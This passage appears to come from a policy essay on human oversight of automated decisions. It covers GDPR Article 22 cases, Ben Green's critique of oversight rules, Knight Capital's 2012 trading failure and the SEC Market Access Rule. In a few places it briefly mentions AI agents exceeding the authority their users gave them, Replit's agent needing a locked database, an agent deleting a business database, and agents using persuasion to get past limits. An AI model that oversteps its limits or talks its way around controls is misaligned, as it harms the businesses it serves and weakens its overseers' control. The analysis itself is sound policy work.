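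Because Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies have a reason to add a token reviewer. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid this way, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have owed her the protections of Article 22.

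Courts can also look at what the reviewer did. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on Article 22. A court would probably reach the same conclusion about a doctor who signs each denial in 1.2 seconds. But the person affected usually has to suspect that a machine made the decision, and then has to go to court or persuade a data protection authority to investigate.

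The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

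The postponement of the AI Act weakens this last presumption because an injured patient can't yet point to a breach of Article 14, though she may still be able to point to one of medical device law.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a refused loan, a lost job, or a company's loss when an agent deletes its business database. It makes the manufacturer pay, but the deployer usually decides how many reviewers to hire. A developer facing such claims has more reason to build a safer agent or require supervision in its contracts, but the incentive for a hospital using the agent to pay for a careful reviewer changes much less.

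### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The 2021 draft of his *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 40 such policies. He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms, while the evidence suggests that people can't do so as intended. The rules then make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

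Some of the evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's predictions still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not reliably judge its accuracy. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green and Kak raise the same circularity that Kolt notes for agents, since people have to supervise algorithms meant to make up for human failings. Overseers also often have many cases and a tight schedule, Green told the Financial Times, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

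Green (2021) proposes that institutions justify their use of algorithms and human oversight, instead of relying on the individual reviewer. A government agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

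One reply is that oversight can work if the reviewer's job suits people. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an overseer is effective if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control and the right intentions. Programmers approved nearly every individual command from Claude Code but rejected 39 per cent of its plans, so the same people can be poor at one kind of review and engaged in another.

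Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be in the process for reasons other than catching errors, such as hearing an objection, treating someone with respect or taking responsibility. A rejected applicant might value talking to somebody even if that person rarely changes the result. These are fair reasons to involve a person, but they don't justify relying on that person as a safety measure.

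Green's proposal could also turn into paperwork, since an agency can write a persuasive justification as easily as a reviewer can sign a form. Green would accept human oversight that is supported by evidence, so the practical disagreement is narrower than it looks. Article 14 could come closer to his proposal if standards required developers to measure how many errors trained overseers catch and to publish the result before a hospital or employer bought the system.

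### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares by mistake. It was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but it acted faster than its supervisors could, so watching it closely was not enough to keep it under control.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

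In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that it had finished.

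Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, with an error message mentioning Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool had no automatic alarm, did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

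In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades covering 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Knight accounted for over half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

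The account where the shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, which was too fast for any person to react but not for a simple program.

Knight bore most of this loss itself. Liability like this gives a firm a motive to look for faults, but Knight did not know this one existed. Ten months earlier, it had lost nearly $7.5 million after another system traded on test data. It fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

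### Checks before every order

By then the law required the missing control. The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38 per cent of daily US share trading.

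The document also provides unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the danger, and the SEC warned that without a rule, "competitive and economic pressures" could compel them to offer it anyway. The SEC did not show that any particular broker had given in, but the practice was already widespread. Banning it for all brokers meant that careful ones would no longer lose customers by refusing to offer it.

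The SEC used a calculation to explain why the checks had to be automatic. A faulty program could send 1,000 orders a second. If each order was for 300 shares at $20 each, a two-minute delay in noticing the fault would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker's systems to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The systems must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. The limits count orders sent, not just completed trades, because a completed trade has already put money at risk. A broker may give less weight to orders that are unlikely to go through, if it keeps checking that its estimates are accurate.

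Under the rule, people still choose the limits, receive immediate reports of trades and review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't rely on a customer's promise to be careful, just as Replit's agent needed a locked database and not only an instruction.

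The SEC estimated that the technology would cost the 1,375 affected brokers about $135 million in the first year, less than a third of what Knight lost in one morning. Some firms expected to pay far more. If every broker had to spend $1 million a year, the rule would need to prevent about three losses the size of Knight's each year for the avoided losses alone to cover its cost. That spending assumption is probably too high, since the SEC found that most brokers already had many of the controls.

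Knight's case shows that a firm can also comply with a rule about automatic limits mainly in its paperwork. In 2011 its compliance staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule. The staff had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order-sending software failed. In 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this was not what the rule required.

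Knight paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3 per cent of Knight's trading loss, so it gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. Investigators could establish the violation from Knight's records, which showed whether orders had passed through a working limit. A regulator enforcing Article 14 would find it harder to prove that an overseer had not understood what she was looking at.

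### What regulators ask of AI agents in trading

The Market Access Rule makes no exception for AI, so an agent's orders have to pass the same checks as any other orders. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms meet their existing duties by monitoring what agents can access, recording what they do, restricting their behaviour and deciding where a person needs to be involved. FINRA does not ask firms to have a person approve each trade.

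EU rules on algorithmic trading are more detailed. A firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat, after which the system shuts the strategy off until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a cap would probably have stopped Power Peg early, and it requires a human decision only when something has clearly gone wrong.

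Even in trading, these limits catch only some failures. An agent could manipulate prices with orders that each look normal, and the SEC leaves most surveillance for manipulation until after the trade. Many agents could also sell at once. If 200 firms each let an agent sell $10 million of shares and all the agents respond to the same signal, they can sell $2 billion without any firm breaking its limit.

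### How far trading limits carry over

Automatic limits suit trading because software can compare an order with the market price and add up a firm's exposure in dollars. Wrongly rejecting an order also usually does little harm, since the trader can correct and resend it. Few medical or legal decisions have all these features.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, illustrates the limits of fixed rules with the example of a manager who buys raw materials. An owner can tell a machine to buy at the lowest price, but a cheap supplier may deliver poor materials or be in trouble with regulators. Fixed rules work when the owner can calculate the best decision in advance, and companies keep managers because circumstances change unexpectedly. The tasks that agents are taking over also differ in whether fixed rules are enough.

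| Task | Limit that software can enforce | Harm that stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trading shares | Price close to the market's, cap on exposure | Manipulating the market with normal-looking orders |
| Paying invoices | Cap on payments, approved accounts only | Paying for goods that never arrived |
| Renewing a blood thinner | Maximum dose, banned drug combinations | Missing a new symptom that calls for a doctor |
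| Drafting a legal claim | Filing deadline, cited cases must exist | Advising a client to reject a good settlement |
| Allocating housing aid | Budget, eligibility rules | Passing over the family in greatest need |

The limits in the middle column are still worth having. They cost little, they aren't subject to fatigue, and an agent can't use persuasion to get past them if they run outside its control. Utah's hard stops for acne prescriptions work this way, and so do the limits on speed, force and dose that Anthropic requires for machinery. A law could make hospitals and banks responsible for such limits, as the SEC did with brokers, and an inspector could test them by submitting a prescription or payment that the system should block.

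Blocking doubtful requests by default is also riskier in medicine than in trading. A broker that blocks a suspicious order loses a little business, but a pharmacy that blocks a valid prescription renewal may leave a patient without a drug she needs. Somebody with the competence and authority that Article 26 describes has to review the blocked cases quickly.

Software can help even when it can't judge whether a decision is right, because it can often recognise what kind of decision it is. An insurer's software can hold every proposed denial for a doctor, much as Medicare's WISeR pilot requires. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 10,000 requests a month, of which 500 are proposed denials, and the insurer pays for 100 hours of doctors' time. The doctors would have 36 seconds per request if they reviewed them all, but 12 minutes if they reviewed only the denials. Twelve minutes is enough to read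 a file, though the insurer would still have to give the doctors a reason to read it.
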